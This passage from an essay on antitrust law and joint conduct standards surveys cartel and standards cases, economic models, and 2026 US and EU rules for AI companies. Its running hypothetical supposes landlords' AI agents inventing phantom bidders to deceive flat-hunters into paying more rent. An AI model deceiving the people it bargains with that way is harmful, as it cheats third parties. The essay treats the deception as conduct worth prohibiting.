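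The Court later took a milder view, holding in 1985 that a purchasing cooperative does not automatically break the law by expelling a member, unless the cooperative has market power or controls something that firms need in order to compete. Expelling a firm from a discussion forum would therefore be fairly safe, while expelling it from a body whose certificate every large customer demands would be riskier but a far stronger deterrent.

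### Is protecting other people a defence?

The National Society of Professional Engineers had an ethics rule that forbade members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. When the government sued, the society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition is good for the public, and a court applying the rule of reason could not decide otherwise for one profession.

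American television is a closer parallel to the conduct floor, because advertisers, not viewers, pay for commercial television. The National Association of Broadcasters had a code that limited advertising minutes per hour, with special limits for children's programmes. It also barred stations from advertising two unrelated products in a commercial shorter than a minute. A station that broke the code could lose the right to display the association's seal.

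The Justice Department sued in 1979, arguing that the code restricted the supply of advertising time. In March 1982 a federal judge held that the rule on short commercials was illegal per se because it made some advertisers buy more time than they needed. The association accepted a consent decree that year, which ended its advertising limits, and then abandoned the rest of the code. The code's benefit to viewers did not protect it from the antitrust suit. Congress restored limits on advertising to children by statute in 1990.

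The code had also kept out whisky commercials. After it ended, each big network could lawfully go on refusing them under its own policy.

A rule against lying has a better defence than the engineers had. The engineers argued that competition was dangerous, whereas Alder and Birch could argue that invented bidders distort competition between genuine ones. In a 1999 case about a dental association that restricted its members' advertising, the Supreme Court refused to condemn the restrictions without a fuller inquiry, because they might protect patients from misleading claims.

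But the applicant gains in the market for flats, while any loss from the agreement falls on landlords in the market for AI agents. American courts have not settled whether a benefit in one market can excuse harm in another. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient where the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders, but doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years finding out. A court would be even less lenient where the danger is an overcharge of 100 a month.

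### Firms can also agree to do too little

In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of 875 million euros. They and Daimler had held technical meetings about cleaning nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust with a urea solution called AdBlue. Between 2009 and 2014 the three companies agreed on the size of AdBlue tanks and the distance a car could travel on one filling. They also assured one another that none of them would clean emissions beyond the legal minimum, although they had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine of about 727 million euros because it had revealed the cartel.

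The carmakers agreed on a ceiling for good conduct, not on prices, so none of them had to match a cleaner rival. This harmed people breathing the exhaust, as at the New York garages, but here competition would have helped them. The Commission cleared some of what the carmakers had discussed, such as their work on a common filler neck for the tanks.

Schinkel and Spiegel (2017), in *Can Collusion Promote Sustainable Consumption and Production?*, examine what happens if authorities let firms cooperate to make products greener. In their model, buyers value sustainability, and firms invest in it before choosing prices or output. If firms are allowed to coordinate their investments, they invest less.

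An invented example shows why. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, sell AI agents to banks that want honest ones. Checking the agents for honesty costs a company 2 units a year and wins it 3 units from a rival that doesn't check.

| | Birch checks | Birch doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Alder checks | 8 each | Alder 11, Birch 7 |
| Alder doesn't check | Alder 7, Birch 11 | 10 each |

Alder earns 1 more by checking whatever Birch does, and the same is true for Birch, so both companies check and each earns 8. If the law let them coordinate, they would agree to stop checking and each earn 10. When landlords want phantom bidders, an agreement could instead raise the standard, but only where the floor is profitable, as in cases A and B.

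The second finding is that firms invest more in sustainability if they may coordinate prices or output but not investment, because higher margins make each customer worth more. Buyers can even be better off if the products are close substitutes and the investment is cheap. Coordinating this way is called semicollusion. Like the guilds' limits on price competition, it helps only where buyers want the better conduct.

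A Dutch case supports the first finding. In 2013 supermarkets and poultry producers planned to replace the cheapest chicken with birds raised in better conditions. The Dutch competition authority objected because it calculated that the plan would cost shoppers an extra 1.46 euros per kilogram for an improvement they valued at 82 cents. In 2020 it reported that the supermarkets' separate efforts had produced better conditions than the joint plan would have required. However, shoppers could see welfare labels on the meat, and an applicant has no such label to show whether to believe a landlord's agent.

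### Could a standard help firms fix prices?

*Minimum Quality Standards and Collusion* (Ecchia and Lambertini, 1995; journal version 1997) finds that a minimum quality standard can make price collusion harder to sustain, whereas competition authorities may worry that a common standard makes it easier. In its model, two firms sell products of different quality, and a public authority sets the minimum that is best for society. The firms start with equal profits and half the customers each. The standard raises the low-quality firm's share of customers to 64 per cent and its profit by 18 per cent, while the high-quality firm's profit falls by 64 per cent. If buyers value quality enough, collusion becomes harder to sustain, especially for the low-quality firm, which now earns more under ordinary competition and so loses less if collusion ends.

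This result depends on what better products cost to make. In Häckner's model they cost no more, and collusion gets easier as products become more alike. Ecchia and Lambertini also assume that a public authority writes the standard. If Alder and Birch write it themselves, they have to meet, and the students who could chat before setting prices charged far more than those who could not. Keeping prices off the agenda, with a lawyer or an official in the room, probably matters more than how the standard changes the products.

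### Standards that shut out small firms

In 1980 an American fire-safety association voted on a proposal to allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings, in its electrical code. Makers of steel conduit had recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The steel-conduit makers said that plastic was a fire hazard. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that the antitrust laws applied to such conduct, and a plastic-conduit maker kept its damages award.

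Critics suspect AI companies of something similar. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and antitrust exemptions (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was speaking personally and named no company, but Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked for such an exemption the week before. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse".

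A standard can protect established firms from new competitors. Fixed compliance costs weigh more on Cedar than on Alder, and a long list of required audits could keep Cedar out altogether. This is less of a worry for a rule against inventing bidders, which costs a start-up very little to follow unless its only advantage over its rivals is lying. The worry is also weaker in Ecchia and Lambertini's model, where the minimum standard hurts the better firm and helps the weaker one.

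Small firms also suffer when the law is unclear. The venture capital firm a16z (2026), which invests in start-ups, told the antitrust agencies that an investigation can be extremely costly even when the conduct is lawful, so small companies may give up useful collaborations that larger ones can afford to defend. a16z has an interest in rules that favour start-ups, but its point about legal costs is sound. A floor would be harder to use to keep out competitors if any company could join, the tests were public and cheap, and the largest companies did not control the vote.

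### American law in late 2026

In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had been in place for 24 years. In February 2026 they opened an inquiry into replacing the guidelines. According to the law firm Pillsbury, they asked about new technologies and information sharing, and extended the deadline for comments to 21 May. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) reports that the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security by August.

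That article reports testimony that antitrust concerns had kept members of the Frontier Model Forum from discussing how to counter distillation (training a model on a rival's outputs). It also acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries keep the companies from cooperating. Its authors helped develop the bill they recommend, so they have a reason to stress the legal obstacle. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, so the obstacle is not absolute. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the companies' requests imply.

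The bill is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced on 23 July alongside a House version. It would let companies share information about six kinds of risk, and also agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI to reduce them. The six are:

1. theft, distillation or weaponisation of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran;
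2. help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons;
3. serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
4. loss of people's ability to oversee or shut down an AI system;
5. AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers;
6. unauthorised access that creates one of them or serves one of the four countries.

Under a bill from Sens. Banks and Schiff, companies that wanted to delay a model together would first have to notify the Justice Department in writing, but would not need its approval. The notice would stay secret. In court, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and almost entirely to reduce a listed risk. Sen. Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) presents the bill as ruling out price-fixing and boycotts. In the bill's text, those exclusions limit only the sharing of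 information, and agreements to delay depend on the test of purpose described above.

The bill would not protect an agreement not to invent phantom bidders, because lying to a flat-hunter is not one of the six risks. It would shelter joint limits on output, the kind of standard that American courts treat most harshly, but leave standards for the everyday treatment of third parties under the ordinary law.

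Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reports that senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. In November lawyers were still debating whether Congress should grant one. Most of the antitrust experts on the panel for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have long justified anticompetitive standards on grounds of safety. Another doubted that the agencies could weigh safety against competition after the engineers' case. The Chamber neither named its experts nor gave a count, so their answers are better evidence of the range of opinion than of how common each view is.

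Rival firms need a statute, not just encouragement from the White House, to be exempt from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge and tacit approval of a price scheme gave oil companies no immunity. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives the companies planning a standards authority a little more help. It guarantees that courts will judge joint research ventures case by case, and it spares those that register from triple damages. In 2004 Congress extended it to organisations that write standards, but not to the companies that take part. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that the Act also excludes agreements that restrict output.

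Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. Just Security objects that this often takes months, which is too slow for an urgent security threat, but a rule against inventing bidders could wait that long. The letter would not bind private plaintiffs or the states, but it would give Alder and Birch an early answer at modest cost.

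### European rules

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors include a chapter on sustainability agreements, and define sustainability broadly to include human rights and animal welfare. A common standard is unlikely to break the rules if it meets several conditions. Any competitor must be able to join, and nobody may force outsiders to comply. Members must remain free to exceed the standard, whereas the carmakers had promised one another not to exceed theirs. Members may share only the sensitive information that the standard needs, and outsiders must have fair access to the result. Finally, either the members' combined market share must not exceed 20 per cent, or the standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality.

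The leading AI companies would probably have a combined market share above 20 per cent, so a ban on phantom bidders would have to pass the test on price and quality. A landlord who missed out on an extra 100 a month in rent might call that a reduction in quality, but this would be an odd complaint to make to a competition authority, since the extra rent would have depended on deceiving the tenant.

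Agreements that miss these conditions can still qualify for an exemption if their benefits outweigh the harm and buyers receive a fair share. The Commission counts benefits to society at large only if the people who receive them overlap substantially with the buyers. For example, drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air. A floor that covered only landlords' AI agents would have a weaker case, since few landlords are also looking for a flat to rent. Covering AI agents of every kind would strengthen the case, because many people who use an agent to bargain will also have to deal with another person's agent.
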